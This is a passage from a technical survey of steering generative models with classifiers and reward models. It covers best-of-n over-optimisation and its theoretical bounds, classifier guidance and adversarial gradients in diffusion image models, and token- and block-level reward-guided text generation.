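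As n increased, the success rate rose and then fell for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. With the fault confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from about fifty draws onwards. The decline was expected because the researchers built it into the scores, but the test shows how small a faulty region can be and still matter.

In the second experiment, the faults arose in training. The researchers took 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each and treated the scores from an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true ones. They trained much smaller reward models to imitate AlpacaRM's preferences, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In half the datasets, they corrupted 25% of the labels to mimic disagreement between human annotators.

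With some of these proxies, the true score rose and then fell, most clearly when the proxy had less training data or noisy labels. With others, the true score fell from the first extra draw, so the best strength was zero. With a few, it fell or levelled off and then improved late. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ matched the peak of the other methods and then stayed almost level as n grew. AlpacaRM is itself a model of human preferences, so the experiment measures how well a small model stands in for a larger one.

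Results for robots are similarly mixed. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into the simulator that scored a robot's options. They found clear reward hacking in some tasks, but a small average gain across all sixty.

All of this tuning requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them once, from a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every output. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the approach to the weights of several combined models, again with a small set of true scores. This is feasible if a reliable judge exists but is slow. If the classifier is the best judge available, nobody can get the true scores needed to locate the peak.

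### How coverage limits the result

Without true scores, one can still ask how much damage a classifier of a given quality could do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this with two quantities. The first is ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true scores on outputs from the base policy. The second is a coverage coefficient, which compares the base policy $\pi_0$ with a better policy $\pi^*$ that one would like to match:

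$$C=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

A lower coefficient C means better coverage. If $\pi^*$ produces only good outputs, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, C is one divided by the probability that the base policy produces a good output. For example, a base policy that succeeds one time in a hundred has C = 100.

With scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the average true score of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most about

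$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a constant factor, once n is large enough relative to C. The first term is the risk of never drawing a good output, and it shrinks with more draws. The second is the cost of trusting the classifier. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, and in the worst case the outputs it favours are the ones with the largest errors.

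The four-action example shows this second risk. The error on D adds only about 0.001 to ε², but best-of-n chooses D whenever D is among the draws. That happens 1.6% of the time with 16 draws, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

One term falls as n grows and the other rises, so there is a best n, proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ ignoring logarithms. The shortfall is then around $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can guarantee a shortfall much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is smaller. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n has a shortfall of about 0.05 at roughly 2,000 draws, while the lower bound is about 0.01. They construct cases in which the shortfall of best-of-n is this large and gets worse as n grows, so a better proof couldn't remove the gap.

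Best-of-n does reach the floor, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter coverage condition. The better policy must never make any output vastly more likely than the base policy does, whereas C limits only how much more likely outputs are on average. The stricter condition is easiest to meet when answers are simply right or wrong.

For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the exponential weight with one that grows in a straight line:

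$$\pi(a)=\pi_0(a)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The proxy score is r, and β sets how cautious the method is. λ is now a cut-off, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws a batch of outputs, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then accepts each output in turn with probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base policy.

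Linear weights limit how much a small lead in score can raise an action's probability. In the four-action example with β = 0.001, exponential weights give D practically all the probability, while linear weights give it about 4%. (The comparison is rough, because β penalises a different measure of change in each rule.) The guarantee on the shortfall contains no term that grows with n, so more draws can never push performance below a fixed level, although a very small β would still give D most of the probability. With the right β, the guarantee matches the lower bound on the shortfall, but that β depends on C and ε, which a developer seldom knows.

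The experiments give stronger support to the claim that best-of-n declines than to the claim that the cautious rule beats it. With the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers according to the weakest of four reward models cut accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the cautious rule 12.4%. The cautious rule had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, often by less than the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the cautious rule, because the researchers reported results for its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that the differences were small because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that case.

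Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* that the linear rule can also be too cautious, because it stopped improving early even where the reward model was still a useful guide. Their analysis favours exponential weights when high-scoring answers are very rare and linear weights when many answers score near the maximum. Their method estimates which case applies to each prompt and sets weights between the two accordingly.

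Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the linear rule penalises harmless departures from the base policy as much as harmful ones. They instead subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. On the same kind of mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws, whereas the penalised version peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning problems, best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score reached 22.1%, twice the accuracy of combining familiarity with that score.

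### A kinder verdict on best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success and error differently from Huang et al. They judge a steered policy by its win rate, the probability that its output is truly better than a fresh one from the base policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the classifier's error by how often it picks the wrong winner when comparing two outputs from the base policy.

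By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method that samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall again has two parts, one that grows in proportion to n times the pairwise error and one that shrinks as more draws make good outputs easier to find. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower limit on the shortfall of every other method. They also show that the linear rule can have a far worse win rate than the best alternative, whatever the value of β.

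Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing a large batch, keeping a fixed top fraction by score, and returning one of those outputs at random. If the fraction is 5%, no output can become much more than twenty times as likely as before, however large the batch. In the four-action example, D would end up with a probability of about 2%. This is a veto with its threshold set by rank instead of by a fixed score. It removes the decline as n grows, but someone still has to choose the fraction, and Sriraman and Block offer no experiments.

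The two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure performance differently. Huang and colleagues average the true scores, so a rare output with an extreme score can dominate the result, and their hardest cases for best-of-n rely on such outputs. The other paper uses a win rate, which counts how often one output beats another but not by how much, so a rare output barely changes it.

Sriraman and Block defend the win rate by arguing that people usually judge language models by comparing two answers, and that reward models learn from such comparisons. A numerical true score may not exist. They also point out that doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not best-of-n's choices.

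These reasons are good when the goal is a pleasant or helpful answer, but weaker when the classifier is there to prevent harm. A policy that is slightly better than the base policy 99 times in a hundred and disastrous once has a win rate of 99%. If the harms differ greatly in severity, the average score is the safer measure, and Huang and colleagues' warning applies. If a judge only marks each action as acceptable or unacceptable, severity doesn't affect the score, and both papers support best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Neither paper provides a way to choose that n without knowing how wrong the classifier is.

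### What the theorems leave out

These results concern a fixed input, or an average over a fixed set of inputs. The best strength can differ between prompts, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where performance starts to fall for each one. A strength that is right on average will be too high for some inputs, and it can become wrong for most inputs if users start asking about different things.

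The theorems also treat each output as a single decision. A game agent or a robot makes many decisions, so a small chance of picking something like D adds up. At 1% per step, the chance of picking it at least once in a hundred steps is 63%. Early choices also affect which situations the agent reaches later. Both papers on best-of-n measure the classifier's error on the base policy's outputs for a given input, but a steered agent can reach situations that the base policy rarely enters, where the error may be much larger.

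These models also leave out users who try to make the system fail. D is rare because the base policy seldom chooses it, and every guarantee here depends on such mistakes staying rare. A user who finds a prompt that makes D common changes both the coverage and the classifier's error.

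## Experiments in image generation

Researchers first measured classifier steering on a large scale with image generators. The base policy was a diffusion model, and an external classifier pushed each partly denoised picture towards a requested label. Stronger steering made the pictures more realistic but less varied. Even a classifier that recognised pictures almost perfectly could push them in useless directions.

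### Fidelity against diversity

Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards one class at a time. The model had been trained without labels on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At a guidance strength of 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class. Higher strengths raised this probability to nearly 100% and improved the pictures. At strength 10, a request for a Pembroke Welsh corgi produced recognisable corgis.

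They used three main measures, none of which comes from the guiding classifier:

- Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region occupied by real ones. It measures fidelity, or how realistic the pictures are.
- Recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. It measures diversity.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) combines the two. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a list of features, and FID is the distance between the statistics of the real and generated features. Lower is better.

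| Base model | Strength | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | Unguided | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | Unguided | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guidance at strength 1 raised the FID of the model without labels from 26.2 to 33.0. In theory, FID should not have changed, because Bayes' rule splits the model's output into classes, and combining them should give the original mix of pictures. The guidance itself therefore introduced errors, either through the classifier's gradients or through the approximation at each denoising step.

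A guidance strength of 10 still helped, probably because the base model was poor. Many of its unguided pictures resembled nothing in particular, and strong guidance moved them towards something the classifier could recognise. In theory, the base policy is reliable about everything except the constraint. This one wasn't, so strong guidance repaired some of its faults as well as imposing the label.

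The model trained with labels is already conditioned on the class, so in theory it needs no guidance. A guidance strength of 1 still cut its FID by more than half. Strength 10 raised precision further but reversed most of the FID improvement, because recall fell to about half its unguided value. When Dhariwal and Nichol tested many strengths on smaller images, raising the strength above 1 steadily increased precision and reduced recall, and FID was best at an intermediate strength.

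FID improved and then got worse because the pictures became less varied, even though the typical picture kept getting more realistic, as measured by precision. The pattern resembles over-optimisation but has a different cause. Whether the loss of variety matters depends on what the pictures are for.

### Why accurate classifiers give bad gradients

Gradient guidance uses only the classifier's gradient, meaning how its output changes when the pixels change slightly. Training rewards the classifier for giving the right output on each training picture, but doesn't directly constrain this gradient.

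A classifier's probabilities can be nearly correct while the slope of its log-probability is badly wrong. Suppose a classifier takes a single number $x$, and its log-probability is correct except for an added error of $0.01\sin(6000x)$. Its probabilities are then off by at most about 1%, too little for an accuracy test to detect. But the error's slope is $60\cos(6000x)$. If the correct slope is 1, the classifier pushes $x$ in the wrong direction almost half the time, and often dozens of times too hard.

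Kawar and colleagues support this point with an earlier proof that doesn't quite establish it. The proof adds the same arbitrary function to the classifier's raw score for every class, which changes the gradients of the raw scores but not the predictions. However, the added function cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities, so it doesn't affect the gradient of the log-probability, which guidance uses.

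Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, supply a sound argument. They construct classifiers with finer and finer ripples, whose predictions approach the true probabilities while the error in their gradients grows without limit. They also prove a positive result for classifiers that meet the same smoothness conditions as the true probabilities. If such a classifier's average KL divergence from the true label probabilities is ε², the mean squared error of its gradient is at most about dε, where d is the number of values that make up a picture. (This ignores constants and logarithms.)

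That guarantee is weak for large pictures. A 128 by 128 pixel colour picture has about 49,000 values, and halving the bound on the gradient's error requires cutting the classifier's divergence to a quarter. Sahu and colleagues also show that the rate can't be improved in general. They advise choosing a guiding classifier for its smoothness as well as its accuracy.

Ordinary image classifiers are far from smooth. An attacker can often follow the classifier's gradient to find a change in the pixels that people can't see but that changes the predicted label. Guidance also follows the gradient, so it can raise the classifier's score by adding an invisible pattern instead of the features of a corgi. Researchers call a gradient that leads to such patterns an adversarial gradient.

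Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial images. Ho and Salimans, who later proposed an alternative to classifier guidance, were more suspicious. They pointed out, according to Kawar and colleagues, that repeatedly following the classifier's gradient resembles an attack on the Inception network used to compute FID. If a pattern that fools the guiding classifier also fools Inception, FID can improve while the images look no better.

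### Classifiers that have never seen noise

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of bad gradients, using the deliberately easy task of generating pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. It compares two classifiers of the same design. One was trained only on clean pictures and recognised 99.2% of new clean ones, but its accuracy on the noisy pictures that arise during sampling was 26.65%, when guessing would give 25%. The other was trained on noisy pictures and scored 64.1% on them, which is respectable because the noisiest third contain no visible structure.

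The researchers then compared the direction of each guidance push with that of the one before. The noise-trained classifier pushed in a fairly consistent direction. Successive pushes from the clean-trained classifier were almost at right angles to each other, as random directions usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Researchers have tried two repairs. The first shows the classifier a one-step guess at the finished picture, which is closer to what it saw in training. A diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture, so subtracting that prediction gives the guess. The second repair steadies the steering direction by using running averages of recent gradients, a technique borrowed from Adam, a standard training algorithm.

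| Classifier | Repair | Classified as requested ball | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | None | 16% | 127 |
| Clean-trained | Running averages | 16% | 128 |
| Clean-trained | Denoised estimate | 39% | 103 |
| Clean-trained | Both | 86% | 24 |
| Noise-trained | None | 97% | 27 |
| Noise-trained | Both | 78% | 34 |

Running averages alone had no effect because the guidance being averaged was meaningless. Combining the repairs brought the clean-trained classifier close to the noise-trained one, but made the noise-trained one worse. Each row is based on only 64 images, so only the large differences are convincing. The percentages are proxy scores because the classifier that guided generation also scored the images.

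In a larger, later study, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) generated about 50,000 images per setting from a model of celebrity faces, steering towards faces labelled female. As noise increased, the accuracy of the classifier trained on clean images fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the noise schedule. Without modification, its guidance disrupted the diffusion model so much that no usable images resulted. Applying the classifier to the denoised estimate restored most of its accuracy, but its gradients were still less stable than those of a classifier trained on noisy images. A long moving average of the gradients, with a weight of 1% on each new one, closed most of the remaining gap.

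With both repairs, the clean-trained classifier achieved a better FID against real faces of the target class than the noise-trained classifier. For every classifier, this FID improved as strength increased, then got worse. The best strength was about 40 for the noise-trained classifier and considerably higher for some of the repaired ones, so a strength that works for one classifier can't be assumed to work for another.

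In the same study, a proxy score greatly overstated the effect of steering. On a larger, ready-made model of high-resolution faces, the guiding classifier labelled over 99% of the steered pictures as female. Yet where the unguided model would have produced a man, the study describes the steered face as only slightly altered, towards features the classifier scores as female. FID against real female faces improved by 7.5 points, so the steering had some real effect.

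### Training against attacks

Adversarial training deliberately smooths a classifier by attacking it while it learns, whereas noise training smooths it as a side effect. Kawar and colleagues added a random amount of noise to each training picture, then moved the pixels in up to seven small steps towards a wrong answer, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake. They then trained the classifier on the altered picture with its correct label. If the classifier's gradients lead to invisible patterns, the attack finds those patterns and training penalises the classifier for relying on them.

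They compared this classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's, which had been trained on noisy images but not on adversarial attacks. Both classifiers steered the same label-conditioned diffusion model at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

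Most of the improvement in FID came from using guidance at all. With both classifiers at a strength of 1, the adversarially trained one had higher precision than the ordinary one (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53), so better gradients slightly improved the trade-off between diversity and fidelity. In the table, the adversarially trained classifier appears to trade a little more diversity for fidelity because the two are compared at the strengths that gave each its best FID, 1 for the adversarially trained classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

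Kawar and colleagues' base model already takes the label as an input, so Bayes' rule calls for no further guidance. This casts doubt on their view that the best guidance strength of 1 agrees with theory. In their own tests on a simpler image dataset, the best strength was 0.125 for both classifiers.

Because FID may itself be vulnerable to adversarial patterns, the study also used human evaluators. They saw 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same label and starting noise, and chose the picture that was more realistic and better matched the label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest had no preference. This is the best evidence in the study, because patterns people can't see don't affect their choices. The gain was modest, and in some pairs the ordinary classifier produced better lighting or sharper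 focus.

### Borrowing a ready-made classifier

Many developers prefer to download a classifier that works on clean images rather than train one on noisy or adversarial images. Training-free guidance applies such a classifier to the model's estimate of the denoised image. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this method is more susceptible to adversarial gradients than guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images.

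Their argument assumes that the classifier's loss, which measures how far its output is from the target, never exceeds C but can jump abruptly as the pixels change. Averaging the loss over random noise of size σ smooths out the jumps and limits the slope of the average to about 0.8 C/σ. A classifier trained on noisy pictures learns something close to this average, whereas one trained on clean pictures has no such limit. The limit is tightest early in sampling, when σ is large, and loosens as the picture becomes clean.

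Shen and colleagues compared a noise-trained classifier with a standard clean-trained one by starting from random backgrounds and following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced an image that resembled the target bird, while the clean-trained classifier's produced nothing recognisable. In another test, they steered a diffusion model towards the indigo bird class and found that the loss could end up low even when the picture was a failure, so monitoring the loss alone would not have caught the problem.

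One remedy is to shift, resize, recolour or partly cover the denoised estimate in several random ways and average the resulting gradients. An adversarial pattern usually depends on exact pixel values, so it tends not to survive these changes, whereas a real wing or beak usually does. The other remedy adjusts the size of each guidance update to the current gradient, to make enough progress in a limited number of steps.

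FID for faces steered to match a sketch was 41.3 with both remedies, down from 52.2 with the method they built on, and the faces matched the sketches more closely. For pictures steered by text, they guided with one version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and evaluated with a larger version. The score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. Evaluating with a different model is a sensible precaution, although two versions of CLIP probably share some blind spots. None of the methods they tested could reliably place one object to the left of another or below it, which they attribute to CLIP.

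Shen and colleagues accept that adversarial gradients can't be removed entirely without training. In an experiment on simulated human movement, they left out the random changes because the score was a formula for the distance to a target and an obstacle, and such a formula has no learned irregularities to exploit.

### Dropping the external classifier

Ho and Salimans avoided the classifier's gradients altogether. In classifier-free guidance, a single diffusion model learns to predict noise both with a label or caption and without one. At each step the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

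$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

At ω = 1, the sampler generates images from the caption in the ordinary way. Above 1, it exaggerates the caption's effect. The method became standard for text-to-image models, but it loses the main advantage of an external classifier, which is that a developer can impose a new constraint without training the diffusion model on it.

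Classifier-free guidance has the same trade-off. *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives typical guidance strengths (ω) of 5 to 30 and reports that high settings cause saturated colours, artefacts and a loss of variety. The paper's explanation is that realistic pictures form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, most of which look like static. When ω is between 0 and 1, a mixture of the conditional and unconditional predictions lies between two plausible pictures and stays on the surface if it is roughly flat there. When ω is above 1, the sampler goes past both pictures and can leave the surface.

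Chung and colleagues identify another error in how the sampler moves to the next step. The sampler first estimates the finished picture, then adds back a smaller amount of noise. Classifier-free guidance uses the exaggerated prediction for both. Their method, CFG++, uses a guided prediction with a weight between 0 and 1 for the estimate, and the uncaptioned prediction for the noise.

Chung and colleagues note that CFG++ is equivalent to ordinary classifier-free guidance with a strength that changes from step to step. With fifty steps, a CFG++ weight of 1 has about the same effect as an ordinary strength of 12.5, so the small weight is a little misleading. The improvement thus comes from how the guidance is spread across the steps rather than from weaker guidance.

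*Classifier-free Guidance with Adaptive Scaling* (Malarz, Kasymov and colleagues, 2025) introduces β-CFG, which directly schedules guidance strength along a curve that starts at zero, peaks in the middle and returns to zero. Strong guidance at the start limits the sampler to a few standard compositions, and no later step can correct guidance applied at the very end. The paper compares FID for 10,000 captions, using CFG++ weights that correspond to each ordinary guidance strength.

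| Strength | Ordinary | CFG++ | β-CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 7.5 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 9 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| 12.5 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 |

FID gets worse as guidance strength increases in every column. CFG++ makes little difference, and at strength 9 it is slightly worse than ordinary guidance, although in Chung et al.'s own comparison it is better at every strength, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The schedule helps more at high strengths and does harm at the lowest. Under ordinary guidance, the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the caption, rises from 0.306 at strength 2 to 0.318 at strength 5, but only to 0.320 at strength 12.5.

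In *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024) returned to guiding the sampler with a classifier, but without using its gradients. The classifier computes the probability of each class from the denoised estimate. If the requested class is likely enough, the sampler applies no guidance. Otherwise it steers away from the most likely wrong class, and the guidance is stronger the less likely the requested class is. Because the method uses only the classifier's outputs, small irregularities in its gradients can't affect the sampling.

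On 512×512 ImageNet images, the classifier-based rule raised the share of images classified as the requested class from 90.0% to 95.4% with no loss of diversity. Classifier-free guidance reached 94.9% and lost a little diversity. Combining the rule with autoguidance, which steers away from the predictions of a deliberately weaker diffusion model, gave the best overall results. All this requires a base model that can already generate images from class labels, so the classifier can improve existing control but can't add a new kind.

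### Pulling samples back

*Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct the drift itself and describes how it builds up. Once a push takes the picture off the manifold, the diffusion model predicts its noise poorly, so the next step starts from a worse place and the errors compound. Adding the gradients for two separate constraints makes this worse, because the sum generally isn't the correct gradient for satisfying both.

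One correction for drift uses a small extra network that estimates how far through denoising an image is. An image that has drifted tends to look as if it belongs to a different stage, and the network's gradient pushes it back towards the current one. In a test that corrupted every step with random noise, the correction reduced FID from 194 to 121, but a correction four times as strong reduced it only to 160. With heavier corruption, the best result was 361, down from 410. The corrected images are still very poor, so the method reduces drift but does not eliminate it. It also depends on the gradient of another learned classifier, which can have irregularities of its own.

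Geometric methods alter the push before the sampler applies it. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) weakens the part of the push that points away from the surface of realistic pictures and keeps the part that runs along it. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) makes a similar correction but takes about three times the usual computation. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) traces the drift to two components of guidance that fail to conserve probability as the sample moves, and bases its correction on them. All three address classifier-free guidance, where the diffusion model itself supplies the direction of the push. They help less when an external classifier gives the wrong direction, since a push along the surface can still lead to the wrong picture.

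### What image measures leave out

FID is unreliable even for pictures. Shenoy and colleagues compressed one set of generated pictures to different qualities and found that FID changed a great deal, while a similar measure based on a newer network hardly changed. FID, precision and recall also describe a whole collection, so precision, like a win rate, hardly changes if one picture in a thousand is disastrous.

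The measures also reward diversity, which many agents don't need. A generator that draws the same corgi every time has failed, but a game agent can play well by always picking the same good move. Low recall is therefore weak evidence that a steered agent would play badly.

High precision in image generation is equally weak evidence that a steered agent would play a text game well. The agent may have to choose between earning points and avoiding harm, whereas the requested label rarely conflicts with the realism of an image. The image experiments have no equivalent of points, so retained competence can't be calculated for them.

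An image generator does not move through a sequence of states the way an agent does. It may take 250 steps, but they all refine one picture, and nothing outside the picture responds. Each step also removes noise, which can repair some of the damage from an earlier push by the classifier. In a game, by contrast, a bad move changes which choices come next.

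## Experiments in text generation

A language model can't revise a token after generating it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. Researchers have tried steering at every token, after each block of tokens, and only after the answer is finished, with quite different results.

### How a score changes the next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Token-level steering adjusts the logits first:

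1. The system picks out the most likely next tokens, for example the top 50.
2. It attaches each of these to the text so far, and the scorer rates each resulting prefix (an unfinished text).
3. It multiplies each rating by the guidance strength s and adds the result to that token's logit.
4. It converts the new logits to probabilities, draws a token and starts again.

Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, so adding s times the score to each logit is the exponential form of the product rule. Suppose that after "The film was", a model gives "dull" a probability of 60% and "moving" 20%. A scorer for positive reviews rates the two resulting prefixes at 0.2 and 0.8. At s = 2, the logits rise by 0.4 and 1.6, which multiplies the odds of "moving" against "dull" by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. "Moving" was a third as likely as "dull" and is now slightly more likely.

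The systems differ mainly in how the scorer learns and how often it has to run. FUDGE (2021), which Yang and Klein tested on couplets, runs its scorer on 200 candidates at each step. According to Mudgal and colleagues, GeDi, from the same period, combines a positive and a negative scorer, so it needs two extra networks. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) reduces the computation needed for scoring by using a small model that learns to predict the final score from every prefix. The model stores its earlier computations, so it processes only one new token for each candidate.

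Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the scorer per generated token for Controlled Decoding, but Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, count one per candidate token. This is because the scorer must read the text with each candidate attached. They designed a scorer that rates the whole vocabulary in one call, which cut the average generation time on a summarisation task from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

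### Tokens against blocks

Mudgal and colleagues steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, with a scorer built from the same model. They compared token-level steering with a block-level version that applies best-of-n to one block at a time. The base model writes K versions of the next block of up to 32 tokens, the system keeps the highest-scoring one, and the model continues from there.

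The simplest test rewarded long replies. Length can be measured exactly by counting tokens, so over-optimisation can't distort the measurement. Choosing the best of six candidates for each block produced about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of fifty whole replies. This is plausible given the earlier bound, which limits the divergence to at most 2.9 for best-of-50 and 0.96 for each block with best-of-six, so three blocks have about the same total bound as best-of-50.

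Token-level steering did worse than this, but it still gave longer replies for a given divergence than retraining the model with PPO, DPO or IPO, three standard methods of learning from preferences. A scorer trained on final outcomes, as in FUDGE, did much worse at choosing blocks than one trained with the Bellman identity. The FUDGE-style scorer's predictions were noisier, which makes the winner's curse worse.

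For helpful and harmless dialogue, a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged whether the steered model or the base model gave the better reply. This judge was separate from the scorer but came from the same model family. Token-level steering did only slightly better than the retrained models. Block-level steering had a much higher win rate than PPO or IPO at the same divergence, but best-of-n did better still. Block-level steering probably trailed best-of-n because its scorer was weak. The scorer picked the reply that people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it. In summarization, block-level steering again did better than IPO and worse than best-of-n.

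Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. The scorer also matched best-of-n on two larger base models without being retrained. Steering took less compute when DPO had already improved the model, because eight candidates per block then matched the results that otherwise took 32.

These experiments show that block-level steering is efficient, but they provide less evidence about how well the model keeps its abilities. Mudgal and colleagues used KL divergence as a stand-in for lost ability and did not measure fluency or factual accuracy directly. They did find that steering towards helpfulness had the side effect of making replies longer. A length penalty removed this effect but lowered the win rate.

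### Searching with a leftover value model

PPO trains two models at once, the policy and a value model that predicts the final reward from unfinished text. Developers usually discard the value model after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to look several tokens ahead.

The method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs repeated trials before it commits to each token. Each trial follows a path through the continuations explored so far, favouring tokens that the policy rates as likely or that have led to high values, with a bonus for rarely tried tokens. When the path reaches a new prefix, the value model scores it, and the system averages that score into the value of every earlier prefix on the path. After the last trial, the system is more likely to choose a token the more visits it has received. In one example, the model had to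 give a positive ending to "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The policy's first choice was "bad", but after the search it was "person".

The main experiment used GPT-2 large, already trained with PPO to continue negative openings positively. The table gives the share of positive continuations and two measures of competence. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest better fluency. The last column measures diversity as the share of word pairs that are distinct.

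| Method | Positive | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 52% | 3.57 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-n, value model chooses | 51% | 3.56 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-n, reward model chooses | 72% | 3.58 | 0.82 |
| Token-level steering by value | 62% | 4.94 | 0.89 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81% | 3.80 | 0.85 |
| Tree search with the value model | 87% | 3.42 | 0.79 |
| Nine times as much PPO training | 86% | 4.12 | 0.82 |

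Tree search with the value model raised the success rate by 34 percentage points, slightly improved fluency, and slightly reduced diversity. Longer training achieved nearly the same success rate but produced less fluent text.

The value model had learned to predict the same reward that the search was meant to raise, so the success rate is not independent evidence. Human raters, a better check, judged the searched text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the unsearched text more positive in 27%. They also rated the searched text as more fluent (50% to 37%) but less relevant to the opening (37% to 44%). When the goal was negative text, the searched version lost on fluency (34% to 44%) and more clearly on relevance (30% to 50%). Perplexity had improved in that case too, so it did not reflect the loss of quality that raters noticed.

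In another test, toxicity fell by about a third, and raters saw little change in fluency. Gains were smaller for a chatbot, where human raters preferred responses generated with search 5 percentage points more often than those from the policy alone. With 50 trials per token, search makes generation take up to about 100 times as long, although the system can reuse part of each search for the next token.

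### Why unfinished text is hard to score

Most reward models learn by comparing finished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this training does not constrain the scores of unfinished answers. A reward model could score every unfinished answer zero and still rank all finished answers correctly. Steering with it would affect only the last token.

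Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how much less accurately reward models judge unfinished answers than finished ones. Seven ordinary reward models, built on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, chose the better of two finished answers 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each answer, they chose correctly 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that drop is unavoidable because a good answer can begin badly.

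Most of the larger models' errors in scoring unfinished answers were avoidable. Nikulkov added two penalties to training, one for intermediate scores that differ from the final score and one for sudden changes in score between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy on half-finished answers rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

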